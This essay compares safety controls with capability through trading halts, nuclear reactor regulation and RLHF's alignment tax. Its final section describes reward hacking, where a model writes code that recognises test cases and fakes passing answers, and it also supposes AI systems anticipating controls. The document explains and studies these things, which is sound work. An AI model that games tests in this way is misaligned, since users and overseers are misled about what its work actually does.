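The best argument for trading halts is that they can stop a run. In a bank run, people withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same, even if the bank would otherwise survive. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) explains that shareholders can start a similar spiral if they sell because they expect others to sell. A halt interrupts the spiral and gives them a chance to see whether the fear is justified. But the paper also calls these rules "ill-understood and understudied", so it does not treat the benefit as settled.

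Halts can also limit the damage from mistakes. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates a stream of erroneous orders sent over a fixed period. A halt uses up part of that period, so fewer of the orders reach the market and the price moves less. This benefit is plausible for an unexpected software error. But the simulated traders do not rush to sell before a halt, which amounts to assuming that *k* is zero, so the result cannot show that halts are worthwhile when traders expect them.

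The 1987 crash provides weak evidence against relying on trading halts. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel already had strict halts and suffered some of the largest total losses. Their markets may have fallen for other reasons, and three countries are a very small sample, but halts clearly did not protect them from a worldwide crash.

### Why it matters that traders can anticipate the rule

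A breaker that is about to open does not make an electrical fault more likely, so *k* is zero in the formula. Engineers can therefore test a breaker in a laboratory with some confidence that the current will behave the same way on a real line. Regulators cannot test a trading halt this way, because people trade differently once they know about it.

Because breakers exist, the owners of a power network plan for more generators and longer lines. This expansion adds usable capability, but it also raises the fault level and uses up some of the protection, much as drivers with better brakes may go faster. It is safe as long as engineers calculate the new fault level and replace weak breakers beforehand. They usually have years to do so, while a trader near the threshold for a trading halt may have minutes to react.

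The magnet effect also differs from ordinary offsetting behaviour because expecting the control can trigger it. Drivers who take more risks because they have better brakes may cancel the brakes' benefit, but traders who sell ahead of a halt they fear can cause it. The same problem could affect any control whose subjects, whether people or perhaps AI systems, can tell when it is about to act.

A better trigger may reduce the problem. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows mathematically that a halt based on volatility attracts the price less strongly than one based on a fixed price. Chen likewise suggests that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. Traders would find it harder to act ahead of a halt based on such signs, but investors would also find it harder to predict when they might be unable to sell, and some might become more cautious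 about holding shares.

An electrical breaker costs money to buy and maintain but has little effect on the current before a fault. A trading halt costs almost nothing to install, but it may do most of its harm on days when the market approaches the threshold without reaching it. Investors who sell in anticipation of a halt may push prices down even though trading never stops.

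## Nuclear reactors, where control made the technology possible and safety rules are blamed for its cost

A nuclear reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, which operators keep steady with materials that absorb neutrons. A reactor needs this control all the time and could not supply a power station without it, whereas a circuit breaker does almost nothing until a fault occurs. But many people blame nuclear safety rules for making American reactors too expensive to build. The rules did raise costs, but nobody has fully separated their effect from those of poor management, high interest rates and accidents.

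### Delayed neutrons and the speed of the chain reaction

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases heat and usually two or three more neutrons. Some escape, other materials absorb some, and the rest split more nuclei. The *multiplication factor*, *k*, is the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the generation before. Power stays steady when *k* is 1, rises when it is higher and falls when it is lower. *Reactivity* measures how far *k* is from 1, and is almost equal to *k* − 1 when the difference is small.

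If every neutron appeared at the moment of fission, a reactor that started at power *P*₀ would after *t* seconds reach

*P* = *P*₀ × e^((*k* − 1)*t*/*l*)

where *l* is the time between generations. With a reactivity of 0.001 and 0.0001 seconds between generations, the exponent after one second is 10. BYU's *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV*, a set of lecture notes from Brigham Young University, gives the result as a 22,027-fold increase. With 0.00021 seconds between generations the increase is still 117-fold, which no operator or motor could correct in time.

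Reactors are controllable because about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 arrive late. They come from radioactive fragments of the split nuclei, after an average delay of 12.5 seconds. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, part of a training handbook from the US Department of Energy, works out the average for a reactor whose other neutrons take 0.00005 seconds:

0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.0813 seconds

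The few late neutrons make the average generation more than 1,600 times as long, at 0.0813 seconds. Dividing that by the reactivity of 0.001 gives 81 seconds, the time power takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. BYU uses a slightly longer delay and gets 83 seconds, with growth of only 1.2 per cent in the first second. Averaging leaves out an initial jump, in which prompt neutrons raise power by nearly a fifth almost at once, but the growth after that is slow enough to give the operator time to act.

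That protection ends if the reactivity exceeds 0.0065, because the chain reaction can then grow without waiting for the delayed neutrons, a condition called *prompt critical*. Power can then rise by several thousand per cent in under a second, according to *Stable Period Equation*, another page of the handbook. Such a surge destroyed the reactor at Chernobyl in 1986. Plutonium-239 has a delayed-neutron share of only 0.0021, according to DOE's *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons Summary*, so its margin is about a third as large. Operators of TRIGA research reactors exceed the limit on purpose, in short pulses, using fuel that the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, says is designed for this. As the fuel heats up, it quickly stops the reaction.

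### A control that is part of the machine

Control rods contain materials such as boron, cadmium or hafnium. The DOE training text *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* divides them into shim rods for large adjustments, regulating rods for small ones, and safety rods that drop in quickly to shut the reactor down, though one set of rods can do all three jobs.

Absorbers also let a reactor run longer. A core uses up its fuel, so designers load more than the chain reaction needs at the start and cancel the surplus with absorbers. They can use rods, boric acid in the cooling water, or *burnable poisons*, which lose their effect as the fuel runs down. Without absorbers, operators would have to start with less fuel and refuel more often.

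Most water-cooled reactors partly control themselves as well. When the water warms, it expands and slows fewer neutrons to the speed at which they split uranium easily, so reactivity falls. In one example in the training text, each extra degree Fahrenheit lowers reactivity by 0.000082, so warming the water by about 12 degrees would cancel the surplus of 0.001. The water takes several seconds to warm, but the fuel heats up immediately, which has a similar effect.

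Reactor control is a *built-in control*, meaning that the machine cannot do its job without it. An *imposed rule* is a requirement that someone else adds to a machine that could already run. Owners install control rods without being told to, but a regulator may have to force them to keep inspection records or build a thicker wall, much as boiler inspectors did. Some equipment falls between the two, such as the containment building, the airtight shell around a reactor. It adds nothing to the reactor's output, but an owner with billions of dollars at stake might want one anyway.

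Of all the historical cases, built-in reactor control gives the strongest support for the saying about brakes, because without it a reactor could not produce steady power at all. But it is a poor guide to imposed rules, because we can't infer from a reactor's need for control rods whether a power company should have to check every weld twice.

### Cohen's case against changing rules

In a 1990 book chapter, reposted as *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (2012), the physicist Bernard Cohen, a prominent advocate of nuclear power, blamed regulation for the rise in plant costs. Large American plants completed in the early 1970s typically cost $170 million, while plants of the same size completed in 1983 averaged $1.7 billion. Consumer prices rose only 2.2-fold over that period, so the real cost rose about four and a half times. Cohen did not think incompetence could explain the increase, because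 the same companies had built the earlier, cheaper plants. Duke Power, which had a reputation for efficiency, paid $181 per kilowatt in 1973–74 and $1,703 in 1985–87.

Cohen gave two explanations. The first was *ratcheting*. As the public grew worried in the early 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor kept adding requirements and never removed any. Between the early and late 1970s, the steel needed for a plant of a given output rose by 41 per cent, the concrete by 27 per cent and the piping by 50 per cent. The time from the start of a project to breaking ground rose from 16 months in 1967 to 54 in 1980, and the time from breaking ground to testing rose from 42 months to 70. Cohen estimated that ratcheting quadrupled the cost of a plant, with longer schedules doubling it and extra labour and materials doubling it again.

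The second was *turbulence*, his name for rules that changed while a plant was under construction. Builders sometimes had to chip out concrete they had already poured. A supervisor who found two pipes in each other's way could no longer just move one a few inches. The pipefitters stood idle while engineers at head office recalculated the pipe's resistance to earthquakes.

Cohen's evidence came mostly from the Energy Economic Data Base, a series of government-funded estimates of what a standard plant would cost at current prices. The estimates leave out interest and the inflation that occurs during construction. They cover both a typical project and a small group of the cheapest ones, and the difference between them is large. If the growth rates he reports for 1976 to 1988 held throughout the period, they produce these increases:

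| Type of plant | Cost growth per year | Total increase after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, typical project | 13.6% | 137% |
| Nuclear, cheapest projects | 8.4% | 35% |
| Coal | 7.7% | 25% |

The cheapest nuclear projects faced the same regulator as the rest, yet their costs rose only a little faster than those of coal plants. In 1987 a typical project spent nearly five times as much on field supervision as the cheapest ones. These differences weaken the claim that the rules themselves quadrupled costs. Rule changes during construction explain them better, since a change would raise costs more for a plant that was further along. Differences in management could also explain them, and some of the cheapest projects may just have been lucky, since they were picked for their low cost.

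The part of Cohen's estimate that depends on delay is also hard to separate from inflation. By his own figures, inflation and interest multiplied the basic cost by 1.45 for a plant started in 1973, with eight years to build and 4 per cent inflation, and by 3.2 for one started in 1980, with twelve years to build and 12 per cent inflation. Delay adds much more to the cost when interest rates and inflation are high, so it is hard to accept his claim that the fourfold increase is "quite aside from the effects of inflation". The estimate also assumes that regulators caused all the delay. The fourfold figure is therefore better read as an upper limit.

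### How much of the increase came from safety requirements

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, looked for the causes in more detail. They first compared the *overnight cost*, which is the construction cost excluding interest, of 107 American plants. Costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. They rose even within each of the four standard designs that American companies built most, and in three of those designs the first plant was the cheapest.

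They then split the cost of one common type of plant into 61 accounts, using the same database as Cohen. Between 1976 and 1987, while the reactor design stayed the same, 72 per cent of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The database's final report attributed the increase to a mixture of new safety rules, constant redesign, rework, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale, but did not state how much each contributed.

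Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated how much safety contributed to rising costs by modelling the containment building, whose dimensions they could take from published drawings. The building's direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 per cent of the increase to on-site safety procedures that interfered with work, such as inspections that caused delays. They attributed roughly another 30 per cent to research and development, including a new design, and the remaining 40 per cent or so to a decline in workers' performance that no rule directly required.

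From 1976 to 1987, the amount of steel that workers installed per hour fell by 40 per cent and the amount of concrete fell by half. Productivity fell five or six times as fast as in American construction generally. In a survey at six plants, workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours. They lost about a quarter of that unproductive time because they lacked materials or tools, which is mainly a failure of management.

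The 30 per cent is the share of the containment building's extra cost attributed to safety, not the share of American nuclear costs that safety rules caused. The building's direct costs made up only 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant. The researchers also had to judge how to divide lost productivity between safety procedures and other causes. Safety's share of the building's extra cost could well be higher, because the new design also had a safety purpose. It lets air cool the reactor in an emergency without an operator's help, but needs a steel shell five times as thick. The study also starts in 1976, after regulators had been tightening the rules for several years.

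Although their headline figures differ, Cohen and the later study both found that the costs of labour, supervision and engineering rose much faster than the price of equipment. Because they relied on the same database, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. They disagree mainly about how much of the wasted labour to blame on the regulator.

### Costs in other countries

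American rules would be a less likely cause of high reactor costs if costs had risen wherever companies built reactors. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compiled overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Earlier studies had concentrated on the United States and France in the 1970s and 1980s and covered only 26 per cent of the world's reactors. Ted Nordhaus argued in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that costs had escalated dramatically only in the United States. The escalation affected the third of the American fleet that was under construction when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979.

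Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, draws on their figures to argue that changing the rules during construction is the best-documented cause. At the median, reactors under construction at the time of the accident cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. Cohen, by contrast, put the cost of the safety improvements that followed the accident at only a few per cent. Both could be right if the new equipment was cheap to buy but expensive to fit into a half-built plant.

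But costs had been rising steeply before the accident. The online discussion *Three Mile Island (1979) doesn’t lead to decline of U.S. nuclear power* quotes a passage, apparently from the same research, about 48 reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. Their overnight cost rose from $600–900 per kilowatt to about $1,800–2,500. The plants still under construction when the accident happened came later in this trend, so some of the 2.8-fold difference would probably have appeared without Three Mile Island.

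Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, argued that the study cherry-picked data and included early experimental and demonstration reactors, which can make later ones look cheap by comparison. They also objected to its use of overnight costs, because these leave out interest. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, interest made up about 35 per cent of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and 65 per cent for those begun a decade later. A plant from the later group would therefore have cost about 86 per cent more in total than an earlier one with the same overnight cost.

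The objection about interest weakens the study's optimistic account of nuclear costs, but it could strengthen the case against regulation. If rules delayed a plant, they caused some of the extra interest, and the rest came from the high interest rates of the time, which regulators did not set.

*Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) also covers seven countries, with 58 per cent of all reactors ever built, and dates the change from falling to rising costs to the late 1960s and 1970s, too early for Three Mile Island to have caused it. Research cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs in France fell when one company repeated the same model, even though the French programme as a whole became more expensive. China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors quickly since 1990, but few independently checked figures are available for their costs. The international evidence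 therefore shows that the American increase was not inevitable, but it does not show how much of the increase milder rules would have prevented.

### What might have happened under milder rules

American companies had largely given up on new reactors before Three Mile Island. Cohen wrote in 1990 that no plant ordered since 1974 would be completed. *Can Nuclear Power Compete?* (2005) counts 100 cancelled orders between 1972 and 1982 and no new ones after 1978. The accident cannot have started this decline. Regulation could have, since regulators began steadily tightening the rules in the early 1970s, but so could several other things.

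AIER (2026), a paper from a free-market think tank, blames activist regulators but also lists causes unrelated to them. Manufacturers won early customers by guaranteeing the price of a finished plant, lost money, and then passed the risk to the buyers. Subsidies encouraged companies to try many designs and to build bigger plants before they had learned from smaller ones. Electricity demand grew more slowly after 1973 than power companies had expected, so they needed fewer plants of any kind. OTA, the technology office that advised Congress, examined demand, cost, regulation and public acceptance together, and called the role of the companies' management "crucial".

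Accidents complicate the comparison further, because they led to new rules and also damaged public support. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 helped to slow licensing four years before Three Mile Island. Milder rules might have lost the industry public support sooner if they had led to more accidents, but otherwise companies could have built cheaper plants with little harm to anyone. Cohen leaned towards the view that milder rules would not have led to more accidents, since regulators in 1967–73 had considered the existing plants safe enough. But he conceded that it is difficult to tell whether a new safety system reduces risk more than its complexity adds to it, and he did not measure the change in risk.

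Opposition could stop a reactor even after it had satisfied the federal regulator, as happened with the Shoreham plant on Long Island. Opponents delayed the plant's construction permit by three years. When it was finished, the county refused to take part in the evacuation exercises that the NRC required. The NRC eventually dropped its objection and granted a licence, but by then the state had offered to buy the plant for $1 and dismantle it. A milder federal rule might have helped, since the exercise requirement gave the county its chance to obstruct, but it would not have made Long Island's politicians want the plant.

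Safety rules probably constrained American nuclear power substantially, and changing them during construction did more damage than their strictness alone. The cheapest projects in Cohen's data are the best evidence for this. Power companies and their customers paid most of the cost, while people living near the plants would have benefited most from any accident avoided. Nobody has measured that benefit well enough to compare it with the cost.

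### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

An attempt in the 2000s to revive the nuclear industry suggests that faster licensing may not be enough. The government had simplified licensing, and in 2005 Congress offered loan guarantees and tax credits. The economist Lucas Davis reports that in September 2007 the NRC received its first application for a new reactor in almost three decades, and 16 more over the following year. By 2020 only two of the projects had reached construction. The owners of one, V.C. Summer in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The expected cost of the other, Vogtle in Georgia, had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion. Workers at these sites installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed.

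On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reform itself and approve reactors faster. In mid-2026 the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) called it possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation. In October the NRC finished the first major change to its reactor rules under the order. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that applicants can now use test results from demonstration reactors run by the Departments of Energy and War, but still have to meet the NRC's own requirements.

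A second rule deals with the hearings in which opponents challenge an application. These often took years, but the NRC now aims to finish most in about a year and the simplest in six months, partly by starting them while its staff are still reviewing the design. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) says that the standards for a licence stay the same. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November the agency also narrowed the work of its independent safety committee to new designs and important safety questions.

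These changes are too recent to have affected the cost of any finished plant. Their likely effect depends on when in a project they save time. At 10 per cent interest, a year's delay adds $10 million to a project that has spent $100 million on design, but $500 million to one that has spent $5 billion on construction. Faster hearings mostly save time before construction, when delay is cheaper, but they would save more money if they also settled disputes that would otherwise force changes to a half-built plant. They don't directly reduce the time workers spend waiting for tools.

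The effect on safety will take much longer to see. Suppose less scrutiny doubled the risk of a serious accident, from one per 10,000 years of reactor operation to one per 5,000. A fleet of 100 reactors would then have a serious accident every 50 years on average instead of every 100. Power companies could know how much the reforms had saved them decades before anyone could tell from the accident record whether the risk had changed.

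## Training AI on human feedback, the main example of alignment that adds capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to give answers people prefer. It is the best evidence that alignment can add capability, because it turned language models that were awkward to use into assistants that follow instructions. No regulator had to make companies adopt it, just as none had to make reactor owners install control rods. But RLHF also weakens some abilities, and most of its benefit seems to come from teaching models to be helpful rather than to avoid harm.

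### From a base model to an assistant

A *base model* is a language model trained, mostly on web pages, only to predict the next piece of text. It may contain a lot of knowledge and still be hard to use, because continuing a text is different from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-3. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more requests for stories, as if the prompt had come from a list of writing exercises. After RLHF, the model wrote the story. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the difference, so it does not show how often GPT-3 failed.

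Their version of RLHF had three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a score. If answers A and B have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

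1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If A scores one point higher, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 per cent. If A scores two points higher, it is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

In the third step, the language model answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. But the reward model only approximates what people like, and a language model trained too hard on its scores can end up producing strange answers that score well. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model produced by the first step. For an answer *y*, training maximises the average of

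*r*(*y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*))

where *π*₀(*y*) is the probability that the earlier model gives this answer, *π*(*y*) is the probability that the new model gives it, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If *β* is 0.1 and training makes an answer 20 times as likely, the penalty is about 0.3 points.

The best possible solution makes each answer's new probability proportional to *π*₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*). If two answers were equally likely at first and one scores half a point higher, then with *β* at 0.1 the higher-scoring answer becomes about 148 times as likely as the other, although people would prefer it only 62 per cent of the time. RLHF can therefore turn a mild preference into a near certainty, which makes a model more predictable but less varied.

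### The first results, in 2022

The *alignment tax* is the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one. If an alignment technique makes the system more capable, the tax is negative.

Ouyang and colleagues called their trained models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the base GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples of good answers. The 71 per cent figure is the fairer measure of what RLHF added, because without RLHF users would have learned to write better prompts.

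The training also used less than 2 per cent as much computing as the original GPT-3 (about 65 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640), though this leaves out the contractors' pay. In tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent).

But RLHF also lowered scores on tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French. Mixing ordinary web text into the training recovered most of the loss, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Raising the KL penalty (*β*) worked less well. The loss was probably small for OpenAI's customers, since classification and question answering made up only about 18 per cent of their requests, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent.

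These results provide little evidence about preventing harm. During training, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first even when a request was harmful, and InstructGPT usually complied with such requests. When users asked for toxic text, it produced more of it than GPT-3 did.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained models to be both helpful and harmless. In some conversations, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. In others, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful answer, so that the researchers could train the model to avoid such answers. The training lowered small models' average score on seven standard tests and raised the average score of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters.

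After RLHF, the large models improved only on prompts without worked examples, and did about as well as before on prompts with a few. This suggests that RLHF mostly made existing abilities easier to reach, rather than making the models know more or reason better. That still counts as usable capability, because most people ask questions without supplying examples.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an earlier Anthropic paper (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), also found that mild alignment methods did not harm large models. But large models do not always improve with alignment training. According to *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI reported in 2023 that RLHF did not improve GPT-4's exam results, and lowered them unless the company worked to prevent it.

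### What newer measurements show

To measure the alignment tax, researchers need the same model before and after training, so they mostly study open models, which are weaker than the best commercial ones. Their results are mixed. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on one open model, gives its scores before and after preference training. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, further trained a Meta model on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports the effects of increasing the strength of alignment in a single model.

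| Source | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | EngGPT2 | Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 53 | 70 |
| EngGPT2 | EngGPT2 | Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 50.7 | 57.3 |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average of five general tests | 76.9 | 71.4 |
| Flexible Realignment | Qwen2.5-7B | Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 56.4 | 61.1 |
| Flexible Realignment | Qwen2.5-7B | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.2 | 65.5 |

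Whether scores rise or fall probably depends largely on what the training rewards. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model, describes preference data aimed at mathematics, coding and reasoning as well as conversation, and finds consistent gains at every stage of training. Preference training has become a general way to improve a model, so a higher mathematics score after it is not evidence that safety training adds capability. Kim and colleagues instead used comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and scores fell by about 5.4 points with either kind.

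Much of that loss was avoidable. When Kim and colleagues trained on a random 5 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons, the model lost only 1.1 points. They then selected 5 per cent by a formula that avoids, for example, pairs of answers with very different lengths. The loss was only slightly smaller, at 0.9 points, but the model matched people's preferences more often than it did after training on the full set. Careless alignment can therefore reduce a model's capabilities when careful alignment would barely affect them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding texts about well-behaved AI to a model's original training data also has only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

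Averages can hide large losses on particular tasks. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a small model on preferences about company filings. Its score for extracting information fell by about half a point, but its score on a routing task fell by 30 points. A loss that size might make the model useless for routing, even though a company that used it only for extraction would hardly notice a change.

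Comparisons between base and trained models also depend on how researchers run the test. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base and trained versions of 16 open models with up to a trillion parameters, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. On school mathematics with eight worked examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama3-70B solved 95.4 per cent of problems and the trained version 91.5 per cent. Without examples, the trained version scored almost 33 points below the base version.

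The test favoured the base models, so the large apparent loss of capability may be overstated. The researchers started each base model's 20 attempts with different first words and let the trained models answer in the usual way, which made the base models' attempts more varied. The test also counted the best of 20 attempts, whereas someone who asks a question once cares about the first answer. The gap also depended on the grading program. On a harder mathematics test, the base version of Qwen3-14B led by 10.8 points under one program and by only 0.8 under another. Munjal and colleagues make no claim about what caused the differences.

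The clearest loss is in the variety of a model's answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that ten answers to the same question fell into 9.3 distinct groups on average for the base version of Qwen3-14B, but only 3.6 for the trained version. The formula for RLHF predicts a loss of this kind, although the trained version had also learned from written examples, which may have contributed. Less variety suits a customer-service tool but not one meant for brainstorming. It also makes a model's uncertainty harder to detect by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree.

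Trained models are also worse at predicting some kinds of human behaviour. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models on more than 10,000 decisions that people made in bargaining, negotiation and other multi-round games. The base model predicted people's decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In single-round games, however, the aligned model was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model. The paper suggests that alignment pushes predictions towards behaviour people approve of, so aligned models miss the bluffing and retaliation that develop over repeated rounds.

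### The case for a negative alignment tax

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, argued in a 2024 post, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, that aligning an AI system need not make it more expensive or less capable. Researchers had long expected that it would, which would give an advantage to any company that ignored safety. AE Studio's main counterexample is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which made models less toxic and dangerous. Every leading company adopted it, in AE Studio's view because they could not compete without it rather than because they feared a catastrophe.

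AE Studio proposes looking for techniques that make AI both much safer and much more capable, because even companies with no interest in safety would have to use them. It suggests that AI designed to take others' interests into account might work this way, because people would find it easier to cooperate with. It also suggests rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. As evidence for this, it cited OpenAI's o1 model, but a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied training o1 this way. AE Studio calls the idea of a negative tax "fairly speculative and optimistic".

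In 2025 AE Studio repeated the argument for policymakers in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, with ten recent papers as examples. Together they support it less than one would expect from ten papers. Several are about getting models to solve more mathematics or planning problems by checking their own work, which is useful but has no obvious connection with preventing harm. Another averages a model's parameters from before and after RLHF, which reduces the loss of its original ability but does not produce a net gain. The essay also compares alignment to the F-16 fighter, whose designers insisted on a light aircraft and produced a better one. But they made it light so that it would win fights, which makes its lightness a good design choice rather than a safety control.

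### Objections to the argument

A commenter on the 2024 post argued that RLHF improves capability because the people who judge the answers reward helpfulness. If a company told them to ignore harm and reward only helpful answers, the model would probably be at least as capable. To see whether this is right, we can split the effect of RLHF into two parts:

total effect = (helpful-only − base) + (helpful and harmless − helpful-only)

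Suppose a base model scores 60 for usefulness, a model trained only to be helpful scores 80, and a model trained to be both helpful and harmless scores 77. RLHF has raised the third model's score by 17 points overall, but training it to be harmless has lowered the score by 3. A company that cared only about usefulness would choose the helpful-only model.

AE Studio replied that RLHF inherently improves both alignment and capability, and that counting refusals as a loss of capability might be a stretch. InstructGPT supports the commenter, because it became much more useful without harmlessness training. Bai and colleagues partly support AE Studio, since their large models stayed very helpful after training for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But they also found that the two aims conflict, because reward models trained mainly on comparisons for one did much worse than chance on the other.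 Harmlessness training may therefore have only a small effect on capability, but there is little sign that the effect is positive.

Alignment also means doing what users intend, and by that definition a model that follows instructions better is better aligned. The commenter's objection therefore does not refute the negative alignment tax altogether. It matters when people use the success of RLHF to predict that methods of preventing harm will also make models more capable.

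Another commenter argued that money spent on alignment is still a tax if the same money would have bought more capability elsewhere. RLHF did well by this standard in 2022. On the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done, it improved the model more than making it 100 times larger had. But that was the first large investment in a neglected method, so the result may not hold for a company now deciding whether to spend a little more on it.

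A third commenter distinguished the average effect of alignment work from the difference in difficulty between building safe AI and building dangerous AI. Suppose alignment research makes every system 10 per cent more useful, but a very powerful system needs five more years of research to be safe. Alignment work then improves systems on average, yet a company willing to build the dangerous system can still build it first. AE Studio accepted the distinction and said it was looking for techniques that would make the safe system the better product.

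Another comment objected that RLHF trains models to avoid only what people can recognise as bad, which makes alignment look better than it is. AE Studio replied that without such training, models would readily explain how to make weapons to anyone who asked. Both points can be true, because training can prevent much ordinary misuse while making some other faults harder to see. A model's usefulness does not show how serious those faults are, because faults that users do not notice have little effect on how useful they find the model.

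### Whether safety scores measure safety

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether better safety scores mostly reflect greater capability, which would make it easy to mistake one for the other. For each of 26 chat models, they combined results from tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics into one capability score, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation between models. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to be less safe.

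| Safety test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers are of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Calibration error | Its confidence matches its accuracy | 20% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

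The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so the first three safety tests tracked capability at least as well as a typical capability test did. A company could train a larger model, watch these scores rise and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*. In a post later that year, AE Studio called this a real and important concern.

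These correlations weaken any argument for a negative tax that relies on comparing different models. A newer model usually has had both more computing power and more alignment work, and the extra computing power could raise both scores. Comparing the same model before and after alignment training, as Bai and colleagues did, is better.

However, a safety test can correlate highly with capability across models and still measure something besides capability. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, stronger alignment of a single model raised its TruthfulQA score by almost 5 points and lowered its school mathematics score by nearly 17. Training can therefore move the two scores in opposite directions, even though they usually rise together across models. The correlations may also have changed, since Ren and colleagues studied models from 2024 or earlier.

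### Cheating on tests and guessing at answers

Greater honesty should also make models more useful for coding. *Reward hacking* means satisfying the test instead of doing the task. For example, a model may write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, but fails on anything else. Suppose a model passes the tests on 70 of 100 tasks, 50 of them honestly and 20 by cheating. Training that stops the cheating may lower its score to 50, which looks like an alignment tax, but the user still has 50 working programs and now knows which tasks need more work. If the model also learns to solve five of the other tasks properly, the user gains five working programs even though the score is 15 points lower than before the training.

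*Countdown-Code* (2026) offers some support for this reasoning. It tracked both the reward for passing tests and the true reward for solving the problem as models trained on coding tasks. Once cheating began, the true reward stopped rising for two models and fell for two others. The timing fits the idea that cheating replaces real progress, but models might also start to cheat because they have run out of problems they can solve.

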